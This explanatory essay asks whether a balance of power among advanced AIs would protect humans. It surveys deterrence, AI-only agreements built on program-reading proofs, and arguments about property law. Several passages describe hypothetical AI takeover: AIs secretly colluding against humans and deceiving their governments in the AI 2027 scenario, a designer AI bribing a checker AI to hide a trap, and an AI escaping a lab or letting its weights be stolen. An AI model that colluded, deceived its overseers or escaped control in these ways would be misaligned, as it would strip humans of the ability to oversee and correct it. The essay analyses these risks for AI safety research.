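# Would a balance of power among AI systems protect humans?

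## The objection and the hope it answers

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence worry that AI systems could one day take control of the world from humans. Much of the worry turns on alignment, the degree to which a system's goals give weight to what humans want. Developers have only imperfect ways of giving a system the goals they intend. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system that gave humans no weight would have reasons to take what humans have. ("Goal" here means whatever a system reliably acts to bring about. The argument does not depend on whether machines have wishes or feelings.)

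How such a takeover might go depends on how many powerful systems exist. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can block any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton with bad goals has no outside rival to correct it. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several parties are powerful and none controls the rest.

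One hopeful view of advanced AI is that, in a multipolar world, a balance of power would keep any one AI from dominating, because the others could and would combine to stop it. The objection is that even if the balance held, it would not help humans. The AIs would guard each other's interests, and power would still pass from humans to them.

### How AIs might deter each other

Suppose several laboratories build very capable AIs at about the same time. One system has a small lead and could defeat any single rival but not several at once. The rivals can see that a lead tends to grow, since more resources allow faster growth, so they have a reason to combine before the leader becomes too strong to stop. The leader can see this too, so it holds back.

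The AI researcher Beren Millidge describes this mechanism in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) and compares it to strategy video games. A strong player's lead over computer opponents keeps growing until the player wins, but human opponents soon form an alliance against that player, and long games between people tend to settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength.

The mechanism fails if the leader can pull ahead faster than its rivals can respond. Millidge argues that this would require the leader to double its capability through self-improvement in much less time than its lead over the next competitor. Training a successor model took three to six months when Millidge wrote in January 2026, so a lead of a few months would allow few rounds of improvement. A leader might also break into its rivals' computers and sabotage their training, which Millidge considers the quickest route to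 dominance. Millidge leans towards a multipolar future on these grounds but calls the whole analysis highly speculative.

A balance would also give humans more than one try at alignment. If the first powerful system can take over the world, its makers have to get its goals right the first time, but they can learn from a failure and build a better system if other AIs can contain the first one. Millidge compares misaligned AIs to the criminals in any human population, who do not bring society down as long as most other people cooperate.

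That comparison assumes that most of the AIs are on the human side, as many versions of the hope do. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made such a case on the Lex Fridman Podcast. LeCun expects each person to have an AI assistant at least as smart as any attacking AI, and the assistant would screen out manipulation much as a spam filter screens email. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) maps the arguments of the podcast's guests. The writer David Brin emphasizes rules more. In a passage that the Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* reproduces, Brin imagines humans looking up at "a great diversity of mega minds" that compete under civil rules and hold each other to account. *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (Brin, 2023) contrasts this with three pictures of AI that Brin thinks can only end in disaster: the corporate slave, the ever-expanding blob and the single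 all-powerful machine.

In the boldest version of the hope, AIs with all sorts of goals, none of them especially kind to humans, would keep each other in check out of self-interest. If that worked, humans would be safe even where alignment had failed. That is much of this version's appeal, but it is also the version most vulnerable to the objection.

### The objection step by step

The objection runs as follows.

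1. Each AI holds back from seizing power because the other AIs would punish it.
2. The AIs punish only what threatens them or something they value.
3. Once humans are weak and no AI needs them, taking from humans threatens none of the AIs.
4. No powerful AI values humans enough to defend them.
5. So the balance among the AIs can be stable and leave humans unprotected.

Step 1 is the hope itself, and it is a premise of the objection. The conclusion is only that the balance among the AIs would not be what stops them from taking things from humans, not that they will take anything. The objection depends on steps 2 to 4, so a defender of the hope needs to refute only one of them.

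Critics of the hope often make a stronger claim, that the AIs would act together against humans. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argued that a balance of power does not help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them, because what matters then is how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), Thane Ruthenis compared such AIs to oligarchs who fear one another but still exploit the same population, and to rival colonial powers that cooperated in enslaving native peoples.

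The numbered argument does not depend on such an alliance. It requires only that the other AIs do nothing when one takes from humans. This makes the argument harder to answer, because a safeguard against AIs conspiring would not address it.

### Three AIs and some farmland

Suppose three AIs, A, B and C, hold nearly all the power in the world, and the stronger side wins any fight. A has a strength of 40, and B and C have 30 each. A could beat either one alone, but B and C together have 60 and would beat A. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how they change when A takes various things.

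| What A does | Strength of A, B and C afterwards | B and C together | Who loses | Which AIs have a reason to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizes B's data centre, worth 10 | 50, 20, 30 | 50 | B directly; C becomes less safe | B and C |
| Seizes some human farmland, worth 2 | 42, 30, 30 | 60 | Humans | None |
| Seizes a great deal of farmland, worth 25 | 65, 30, 30 | 60 | Humans directly; B and C become less safe | B and C |
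| Divides that farmland with B and C in proportion to strength | 50, 37.5, 37.5 | 75 | Humans | None |

If A took the data centre, C would lose no property but would still have a reason to fight, because B and C together would then only match A. One more theft would make A stronger than both combined. A can foresee this, so it leaves the data centre alone.

Now suppose A takes a little farmland and covers it with solar panels. The people who lived off that land lose their food. B and C lose nothing, their joint margin over A barely changes, and they would lose more than 2 by fighting A. If A's small gain does trouble them, they would lose less by seizing farmland of their own than by going to war. That would restore the balance but leave humans with even less land.

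The third row is the best case for the hope. A grab that would make A stronger than B and C combined provokes them, and humans might keep their land as a side effect. But B and C are protecting their position relative to A, and dividing the land in proportion to strength protects that position equally well. If every AI grows by a quarter, B and C can still stop A. In a footnote, Millidge raises a deal of this kind as an obvious way out of a stalemate. The AIs would cooperate and share the universe according to their relative power on Earth.

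### How a defender of the hope can answer

A defender who rejects step 2 would say that AIs might punish rule-breaking whoever the victim is. Bostrom described how this could work. Agents that follow a moral code give preferential treatment to others that follow it, and if enough of them do so and can tell who complies, the rest benefit from joining. If the code forbade taking land from humans and required its followers to shun anyone who did, C would act against A without owning the farmland or caring about the farmers, because C's own standing with the other followers would depend on doing so. But nothing in this mechanism favours a code that covers humans, since AIs could enforce a code that protected only AIs in the same way.

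Someone who rejects step 3 would say that the seizure does threaten another AI. Perhaps B buys something from the people on the land. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a case in which an AI too strong for humans to punish still has to compete with rival AIs for what humans produce. Or perhaps humans keep enough strength to be useful allies, as small states sometimes are. If A had already seized the data centre, the two sides would each have a strength of 50, and humans with a strength of 1 could decide the fight. These answers hold as long as humans have something to sell or some force to add, but the objection is about the time after that.

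Step 4 is false if some powerful AI does care about humans. If C does, it will treat the farmland as its own to defend, provided it cares about the farmers enough to outweigh what it would lose in the fight. A commenter on Ruthenis's post thinks this would happen naturally, with AIs that are at least partly aligned forming a coalition around that shared trait and the misaligned ones banding together in response, much as the Allies and the Axis did in the Second World War. But this kind of protection depends on alignment having succeeded, at least in C, so it loses the appeal of the boldest version, which didn't require alignment.

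### What would count as a catastrophe

"Unprotected" can cover several quite different futures.

- **Extinction.** Humans are dead.
- **Disempowerment.** Humans have lost, for good, the ability to shape what happens, whether or not they survive or live well.
- **Safety with a small share.** Humans live securely and perhaps richly, but own a tiny part of a much larger world.

The last two can look alike from outside, but they differ in whether the humans can still secure their own position. People who live comfortably only because the AIs happen to leave them alone have no power, even if they own a lot.

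Suppose that AIs come to own 99.99 per cent of the reachable universe and humans 0.01 per cent. The universe is so large that this share would still make every person far richer than anyone alive today. Somebody who cares mainly about human lives and living standards would call this a triumph, while somebody who cares mainly about how the universe as a whole is used might consider it almost as bad as a violent takeover. The two may agree on every prediction and disagree only about whether to call this future a catastrophe.

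Writers differ on what counts as a bad outcome for humans. Karnofsky counts humans as defeated if AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain them all, so humans with a small but secure share would not count as defeated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats catastrophe and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. For any route to either, it considers why the available means of correction would fail. Aydin Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, compares outcomes with life before AI and shows that a peaceful bargain can leave humans worse off than they were then.

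However, confusion over outcomes does not explain most disagreement about AI risk. Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare thousands of pairs of opposed arguments about existential risk from the podcast. About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over causes and forecasts, and 11 per cent were over values. The published shares leave only about 4 per cent for definitions, though speakers left about two-fifths of their definitions unstated, so the method had to infer many of them. Still, most of these speakers appear to expect different things to happen, and agreeing on terms would not reconcile them.

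### Sudden division and slow transfer

Humans could lose power to a group of AIs in an afternoon or over decades. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three cases using the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability of AIs to kill or disempower all humans if they try. A single AI might have this advantage alone, or a set of AIs might have it if they coordinate. A set of AIs might also disempower humans without coordinating, because each seeks power for itself within the same period, whether short or long.

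In the coordinated case, A, B and C agree on how to divide the world and then do it suddenly. Carlsmith points out that the balance itself may make this more likely. If humans can restrain a powerful Agent A only by relying on Agents B, C and D, then those agents together may well be strong enough to take over. It doesn't strictly follow that they could, since they may have no private channel for planning. Carlsmith thinks preventing such channels could work for systems somewhat above human level but would be difficult for far more capable ones.

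Carlsmith considers the slow case easier to prevent because it gives humans more time to notice each grab for power and reverse it. But his example is an AI that escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto other servers. That is a defection, an attempt to take power or resources by breaking rules that the others keep, and deterrence punishes defections.

A slow shift can also be entirely lawful. A buys the farmland at the market price, B and C outbid humans for the next field and for the electricity, and human wages fall as AIs take over the work. Even AIs that punished every breach of the rules would find nothing to punish. Jan Kulveit and coauthors described this kind of process in 2025 and called it gradual disempowerment.

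### Where the argument comes from

In one of the best-known versions of this hope, the economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept could protect human property in a world of much more capable machines.

Bostrom discussed multipolar outcomes at length in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 17* (2015), covers the opening part of the chapter on them, which is mostly about economics. Bostrom assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, with little regulation and strong protection of property. Human wages then fall to about the price of the machines, perhaps below what a person needs to live. Capital earns all the income. Humans who own some of it become very wealthy, and the rest depend on charity or redistribution.

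The wealth of those human owners depends on property rights holding, and the five-step objection casts doubt on whether any of the AIs would have a reason to uphold them. A world with many AIs also may not stay multipolar in Bostrom's sense. A singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals, so if A, B and C bound themselves to a common settlement and enforced it everywhere, they would together count as a singleton.

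In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, responded to such hopes by claiming that sufficiently advanced AIs could make agreements with each other that humans could not join.

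## Whether AIs could make agreements that humans cannot join

The claim that AIs could make agreements humans cannot join comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In item 34, Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any human, each with a different goal. He expects them to cooperate with each other and not with humanity, partly because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In item 35, he adds that once AIs can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, the whole group could probably behave like a single agent, and humans cannot stay safe by playing the AIs off against each other.

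In an example from Yudkowsky, humans ask one AI to design a system of molecule-sized machines and a second AI to check the design for traps. The designer secretly wants as many staples as possible, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it gains more by approving the design than by reporting a trap. Yudkowsky thinks AIs of human-level intelligence could not make such an agreement.

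Agreements that only AIs can join would weaken the hope that humans could decide a fight between evenly matched AIs, because AIs that can bind themselves to a settlement do not need to fight.

Agreements between AIs depend on verification, since a promise is worth little if the other side can break it later. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists three ways AIs might verify each other's commitments: they could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be visibly trustworthy, or jointly build a third AI that both trust.

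### Programs that read each other

Mutual inspection has the most developed theory. Suppose A and B have agreed to stop building weapons, and each can keep the deal or secretly break it. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps the deal | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the deal** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by breaking the deal. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it. The same is true for B, so both break the deal and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by keeping it. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Here A and B play it only once, so neither can punish the other afterwards.

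Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, let each player hand in a computer program that makes the choice and can read the other player's program. Suppose A and B both hand in this one:

> If the other program is identical to mine, keep the deal. Otherwise, break it.

The two texts match, so both programs keep the deal and each side gets 3. If A submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so B's program breaks the deal and A gets 1 at best. Neither side can gain by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

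Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that with any number of players, programs of this kind can support any outcome that gives each player at least its "threat point". A player's threat point is the most it could still get if all the others acted to hold it down. If one player submits a different program, all the other players' programs punish that player.

This theorem would not protect humans even if they could submit a program of their own. If twenty AIs could leave humans with almost nothing, that is the humans' threat point, and the theorem allows deals that give them no more. It also allows generous deals, but such an equilibrium only deters a player who deviates alone, so the twenty AIs could still switch together to a program that leaves humans out.

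### Cooperation by proof

A deal that depends on two programs having identical text is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one irrelevant change to either program, such as an added comment, stops them from cooperating with each other. AIs from different companies would never match, so they could not make a deal this way.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison of texts with logical proof. Yudkowsky was one of the co-authors. Their program FairBot keeps the deal if it can prove that the other program will keep the deal with it. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other, but a theorem by the logician M. H. Löb gets them out. It holds that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system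 can also prove the statement itself. The argument then goes like this:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots keep the deal".
2. If that statement has a proof, each FairBot can find it, learn that the other will keep the deal, and so keep the deal too.
3. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the formal system can prove this from the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement itself. Both FairBots find the proof and keep the deal.

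This works even if the two FairBots use different programming languages. If the logic is sound, FairBot never keeps a deal that the other side breaks.

A program can also predict another by running it. Two programs that always run each other would loop forever, but they can avoid this if each occasionally keeps the agreement without running the other first. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that run their opponents and finds them fairly robust, because they respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same.

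Humans fit badly into all these schemes because they could not follow the proofs about a superintelligence and have no source code for a FairBot to prove things about. Another program from the 2014 paper, PrudentBot, shows what might happen to them. PrudentBot keeps deals with FairBot and with copies of itself, but it exploits a program that keeps deals with everyone. Barasz and colleagues defend this by comparing it to having a cold. A person owes the virus no favour for not mutating into something worse, since the virus did not base its behaviour on a prediction of what the person would do. Humans who cannot predict what an AI will do are in a similar position to the virus. They can respond to what the AI has already done, which helps in repeated dealings but not in a game that is played once.

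### From short programs to neural networks

According to Barasz and colleagues, these proofs do not yet mean that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code artificial and warn that the computations might be intractably long. They also leave open how three or more agents would agree to divide a prize, which they expect to be harder than cooperation between two. Item 34 describes cooperation among twenty agents dividing a universe as the "natural and obvious equilibrium", but the theory does not yet show how they would choose among the many possible divisions.

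Current AI systems are also very different from FairBot. They are neural networks, huge collections of numbers produced by training, and a copy of the numbers does not reveal what the system will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky makes this complaint in another item on his list. He expects superintelligences to read each other much better, but he allows in item 35 that they may have only probability distributions over each other's code. Their cooperation would then depend on estimates that could be wrong.

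Even an AI that was excellent at reading another AI's network would have to know that the network it was shown is the one running the other side's machines, and that there are no hidden copies. The other AI might also change itself to pass the inspection. Yudkowsky warns that when humans train an AI against a detector of bad thoughts, they partly select for bad thoughts that are harder to detect, and AI inspectors would have the same problem.

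One way round this is for each AI to write a short program and give it control over a single decision, so that the other side needs to read only the program. Recent experiments suggest that language models can already do some of this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to read 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time without comments or informative class names, and 84 per cent of the time when nearly every name in the code was scrambled. Guessing would be right half the time. Today's models are far stronger than o4-mini, so they would probably do better.

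Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies simply to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs read their opponent's code most in the first round, then relied more on how the opponent had played. In a simulation of how the three types would spread over time, both the honest cooperators and the deceivers could become stable populations in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game about collecting coins, the plain payoff-maximizers took over. So being able to read each other's code in full did not reliably produce honest cooperation, even with only two players.

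*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a looser version, in which language models act as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. This would avoid the need for formal proof but bring back the risk that the models misread those policies.

Short programs could also let humans join these agreements. If a program is clear enough for a rival AI to check, humans may well be able to check it too, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list inspection by regulators as an advantage. Two superintelligences might prefer programs that only they can follow, but humans would at least know that they could not read them, and could refuse to let them run while they still had the power to do so.

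### Redesign for trust

An AI whose network is too tangled to inspect might rebuild itself in a form that others can check. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, describes something similar in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario from 2025. An AI called Agent-4 works out how its own mind functions and designs a successor, Agent-5, with much of its network rewritten as readable code, although the code is very long and arcane. In the story, this makes Agent-5 more capable. The ability to rewrite a network this way could also make an AI easier for a rival to trust.

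The AI would have to understand itself well enough to rewrite its mind without losing its goals. It would also have to prove that no copy of the old version remained. Going first is risky, because if AI A becomes readable before AI B, B learns A's plans and weaknesses without revealing its own. They could reduce this risk by becoming readable in small steps.

Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post responding to items 34 and 35, raises two further doubts. An AI's values may not exist as an explicit formula that other AIs could read, and those AIs may be unsure whether it is lying about the code and data it uses. The post leaves open whether these problems would cripple negotiations.

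Humans cannot rewrite their brains so that others can read them, though a government can publish its budget, admit inspectors or put a decision under the control of software. But a promise not to shut down an AI ten years from now depends on officials who may not be in office yet, and inspecting today's government cannot show what they will do.

### A successor that serves both sides

The third method does not require lasting trust. A and B design a new AI that pursues a compromise between their goals, then let it replace them both. *AI 2027* illustrates how this might go, though as fiction it is not evidence that it would happen.

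In one of the scenario's two endings, the American AI Agent-5 and the Chinese AI DeepCent-2 have different goals, and neither AI's goals include human welfare. They secretly agree to support each other's interests against the humans, while each persuades its own side to build up weapons against the other country. In 2029 the two governments make peace, and the AIs propose replacing themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Its official purpose is to help both countries flourish, but its real goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs.

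Cheating is risky because the replacement happens gradually. The AI Futures Project points out that if one side broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, as well as everything the other side has. Hidden data centres would be risky too, because the new AI would search for them.

Human governments sign this treaty, and international monitors watch the old AI being removed from the chips, but the humans cannot tell what Consensus-1 will try to achieve. So the problem may be that humans agree to something they cannot understand, rather than that they are excluded from the agreement.

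To build a joint successor, the AIs must also have solved alignment for themselves. Each must be able to give a new AI the goals it intends and to spot any bias the other has slipped in. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, argues that advanced AIs may fear misalignment in their own successors, just as humans do. Gatlen also finds the deal between Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart implausible, because one is much stronger than the other and the negotiations would be difficult.

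Consensus-1 appears again in the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where three AIs design it. This is not a second, independent prediction, because the scenario's author took the idea from *AI 2027* after other endings ran into problems. The author was unsure whether this reflected something about the world or only a lack of imagination.

### Who can see inside whom

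The humans who own an AI system can currently see far more of it than a rival company's AI can. They have full access to its network and can run any test on it. The rival's AI normally has no such access, since companies guard their networks closely.

If a method let one AI verify that another was honest, the second AI's owners would want that method too, and they would have every reason to use it first. It is therefore odd to assume that AIs will find it easy to trust each other while humans find it very hard to align them, since progress on one problem should usually help with the other.

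Humans could lose this advantage in two ways. First, AIs might get access to each other by theft. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its network so that the Chinese AI can study it and become its ally. Second, AIs might become so capable that only a mind like theirs could use their methods of inspection, and owning the network would then not help humans much. Yudkowsky's claim is mainly about this later stage, so humans' current advantage does little to refute it.

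### Asking AIs to check the deal

Humans might not need to understand an agreement themselves if AIs could check it for them. Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests that some AI systems could critique, supervise and even rewrite others. Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that checking research is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. He also thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about tools for reading neural networks.

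The staples and paperclips example challenges this kind of hope, because a checker is no use if the designer can bribe it. Bayesian Investor describes several defences proposed by the researcher Eric Drexler. Developers could use many different critics, any one of which could expose a deception. They could also give each system only the information its task requires, and use copies with no memory of earlier tasks.

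The extra critics help less the more alike they are. Suppose each of ten critics has an 80 per cent chance of taking a bribe. If they choose independently, all ten take it about 11 per cent of the time. If they come from the same training and always choose alike, all ten still take it 80 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's argument implies that they would choose alike, because the designer can offer each of them a share of the universe, which would serve nearly any goal.

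One critic that cared more about humans than about the bribe would be enough to expose the deception, so the hope depends on aligning at least one critic. Bayesian Investor gives Drexler's ideas a 50 per cent chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution, and doubts that a typical software developer would pay for them unless pressured to. Christiano is optimistic, but agrees that humans would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful unaligned AIs were already running.

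### What an agreement would change for humans

An agreement among AIs doesn't necessarily harm anyone outside it. If twenty AIs promise not to attack each other, humans are no worse off unless one of the AIs wants to take something from humans and the others let it. AIs could also use the same methods to bind each other to leave humans alone, if some of them wanted that. In the 2026 scenario, one of the three AIs is loyal to humans, and the deal leaves humans Earth and a quarter of space.

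AIs that cannot trust each other might want humans as allies, informants or neutral inspectors. If the AIs could verify each other's promises, they would not need humans in these roles, and humans would lose that leverage. But distrust among AIs could also lead to a war that humans would have to live through.

Humans can still join agreements about things they can see and count. For example, in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, the parties enforce their treaty before Consensus-1 is ready by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cutting the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. Human inspectors can check both measures without knowing what any AI wants, but the measures are very costly and the AIs do not expect them to last.

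Bayesian Investor thinks AIs of roughly human intelligence are unlikely to cooperate this closely, because evolution selected humans heavily for the ability to model one another and developers will probably put less weight on that skill in AIs. Humans could then still have enough bargaining power, for a period, to get some of their values into whatever the AIs agreed on. Bayesian Investor does not predict how long that period would last.

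## Whether law among AIs would protect human property

Humans might keep their property without joining or understanding the AIs' agreements. AIs that own things will need rules about who owns what. If the same rules covered humans, the AIs would protect human property in the course of protecting their own. Robin Hanson's 2009 argument rests on this idea.

### Retiring among robots

Hanson asked a class of students what kind of robots they would want in the future, and most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, most of the two dozen experts accepted very capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had overlooked how people choose a country when they have to move abroad. Such people look for a place where they can prosper and where theft and violence are rare, rather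 than one with stupid and sickly inhabitants or one picked from surveys of national values.

As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, Hanson advises us to want robots that are productive and obey the law. Later, humans will have few skills to offer, and they will be like someone choosing a country to retire to, who mainly needs the locals to respect property. Hanson's main condition is that the robots use the same law with humans as they use among themselves. Humans could then live safely on their savings. Their share of the wealth would be small, but in such a rich world even a modest income would buy a comfortable life.

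One advantage of law is that outsiders can often check whether someone obeys it. Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, compares AIs to large organisations in this respect. An inspector can find out whether a company gave its staff proper toilet breaks, but hardly anyone could tell whether its break policy was the best one by some agreed set of values. Similarly, humans who cannot follow an AI's plans might still notice that it had taken their land.

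Hanson's argument depends on each robot expecting trouble from the others if it breaks the law, not on robots valuing the law for its own sake. It might otherwise seem that engineers who can make robots obey the law could also give them other good values, and law would then add little.

### Why selfish agents might keep the law

Grace at first doubted that law among AIs would protect human property. A powerful AI seems to gain by taking a person's property whenever the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the person would have produced with it. Once machines can cheaply replace the person, theft will often be the better choice. Grace responds that this calculation describes one AI dealing with one person, and that a world with many of each may work differently.

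Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants, and everyone suffers from constant conflict. Grace describes law as a commitment by a very large group to take the victim's side in any smaller conflict. A strong agent that robs a weak one then faces an opponent much stronger than itself. But some members of the group might want to break this commitment and rob a minority that cannot defend itself.

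1. The plotters need a majority, measured by power, or the rest will punish them.
2. To build a majority they must approach other members, and anyone they approach may report them. Keeping quiet about a plot can also bring punishment, so reporting it is the safer choice.
3. Each new recruit makes exposure more likely, and a bigger plot alarms the others more.
4. If the plot succeeds anyway, the robbers belong to a smaller group, and everyone in it has seen a majority rob a minority without punishment.
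5. The next plot is easier, because each member now has more reason to expect the others to join.
6. Members who might be the next victims can foresee this, so they have a reason to resist the first robbery.

Some members may be confident that they will never be victims. That helps the plotters only if the confident members together hold a majority of the power. Otherwise the plotters also have to recruit members who fear becoming victims.

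Hanson (2009), in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, had made the same argument with an example from a 1994 essay. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they know that blond people might be killed next week. Hanson thinks societies leave their retirees alone partly because people fear being next and partly because organising to rob them would itself take substantial resources.

If the argument is right, it refutes one step of the five-step objection, the claim that taking from weak and useless humans threatens none of the AIs. Taking from them would threaten any AI that could later end up in a minority.

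The six steps don't depend on human nature, but the stability of real societies might. Grace suggests that it may come from compassion or conformity, which AIs might not share. To see how well law protects people without compassion, Grace suggests looking at those whom most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Grace's impression is that law usually leaves them much better off. But Grace had not studied this closely, and a majority can easily rob a minority while pretending to do justice.

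The number of powerful agents also matters. Three agents that together match everyone else's power can organise a takeover far more easily than millions of people can. In the farmland example, where three AIs hold nearly all the power, a plotter needs to approach only two others and has almost no one to hide from. Grace's mechanism works best when there are many powerful AIs, however many powerless humans there are.

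### How much distrust would be enough

Suppose humans own 10 per cent of the world's wealth and AIs own 90 per cent. If the AIs take everything, their wealth rises from 90 to 100. But the robbery might also make them distrust each other, so that they spend more on guards and invest less. If that destroyed 15 per cent of their wealth, they would end up with 85 and would have done better to leave humans alone.

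In general, the robbery profits the AIs only if distrust destroys a smaller fraction of their wealth than the share humans owned. The table ignores the cost of the robbery itself.

| Share that humans own | AIs' wealth before the robbery | AIs' wealth just after it | The robbery pays if distrust destroys less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 | 100 | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 90 | 100 | 10 per cent |
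| 0.01 per cent | 99.99 | 100 | 0.01 per cent |

On this reasoning, humans are safer with a small share of property than with a large one. The AIs might accept a good deal of chaos to seize half of everything, but if humans owned only a ten-thousandth, even slight distrust would do the AIs more harm than the seizure was worth. This reasoning treats the AIs as a group, however, and a weak AI that fears losing everything in the next seizure would object sooner than a strong one.

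Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, expects that robbing humans would do great damage. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's property, which is worth roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make the seizure legal, and they would easily win a war. Assadi's main explanation is that total confiscation would destroy trust in property everywhere.

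The historical evidence comes from Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also recovering from a world war and fighting a civil war, so confiscation cannot account for the whole decline. The Bolsheviks took property from people who were running farms and factories, and who then had less reason to work. Filan objects that humans who produce nothing would not produce any less after being robbed. All the damage would have to come from AIs that feared for their own property.

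### Where the law might stop

Grace found a weakness in the precedent argument. AIs might treat the difference between humans and machines as a focal point, a dividing line that parties settle on without talking because each expects the others to pick it. The law would then protect AIs but not humans.

A line like this removes both dangers that deter plotters. If every AI expects the other AIs to side against humans, they can all join in without being recruited, so there is no plot to report. The robbery also sets a weaker precedent, because each AI can regard humans as a special case as long as no equally obvious line divides the AIs from one another. Distrust would then do almost no damage, and by the rule above, even a tiny human share would be worth taking.

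The United States before its civil war shows that a society can protect one group's property and deny another group the same protection for generations. White Americans had secure property and courts to defend it, while the same legal system let them own Black people and take everything those people produced. Few white Americans concluded that they would be enslaved next. Fear of setting a precedent did not end slavery, which lasted until the war.

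Grace therefore advises keeping the line between humans and robots from becoming obvious. A great variety of robots, mixtures of human and robot, and trade and friendship between the two sides would all help. Separate laws for humans and robots would be a terrible idea. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, similarly advises that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both.

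Hanson explains in an earlier post how mixing with other groups protects a group. Members hear early about any plan to rob them, and they can retaliate against the people who proposed it or suggest another target. Robbing them would also disrupt the affairs of everyone who deals with them. Hanson observes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations and sharply segregated classes.

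Assadi doubts that a future conflict would set all AIs against all humans, because most natural ways of dividing the world do not lead to war. The conflict might instead be between two coalitions of humans and AIs or, once human labour is obsolete, between two groups of AIs. Humans would not be the target in that last case, but neither side would have much reason to spare human property that got in the way.

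### Pensioners and obsolete machines

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, defended the law argument in an online exchange with people who expect AIs to take over. He argued that human weakness makes humans easy to defeat but also means that AIs gain little by defeating them. A billionaire has no need to rob a minimum-wage worker, who doesn't threaten the billionaire's position. AIs could likewise become far richer than humans by selling their work, and they would then want stable property rules to protect their earnings.

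Barnett compares humans to people over 80. Societies could take the wealth of the very old, but other people would wonder whether they might be next. Pensions even pay an income to people whose labour is no longer worth much. AIs will age too, as newer models make them obsolete, and they may then want the same protection. Barnett suggests that they may see humans as one generation among many, though one with a unique role in history. But Barnett worries about a large war among AIs, in which humans could suffer badly without being anyone's target.

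In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that an American with a six-figure salary gives up roughly 20 per cent of it to old people through taxes. Few such earners would give that much to strangers voluntarily, but they pay because the alternatives, such as emigrating or becoming an outlaw, are worse. Patel adds that they might well leave if the rate were 99 per cent, so humans should not ask too much of AIs either.

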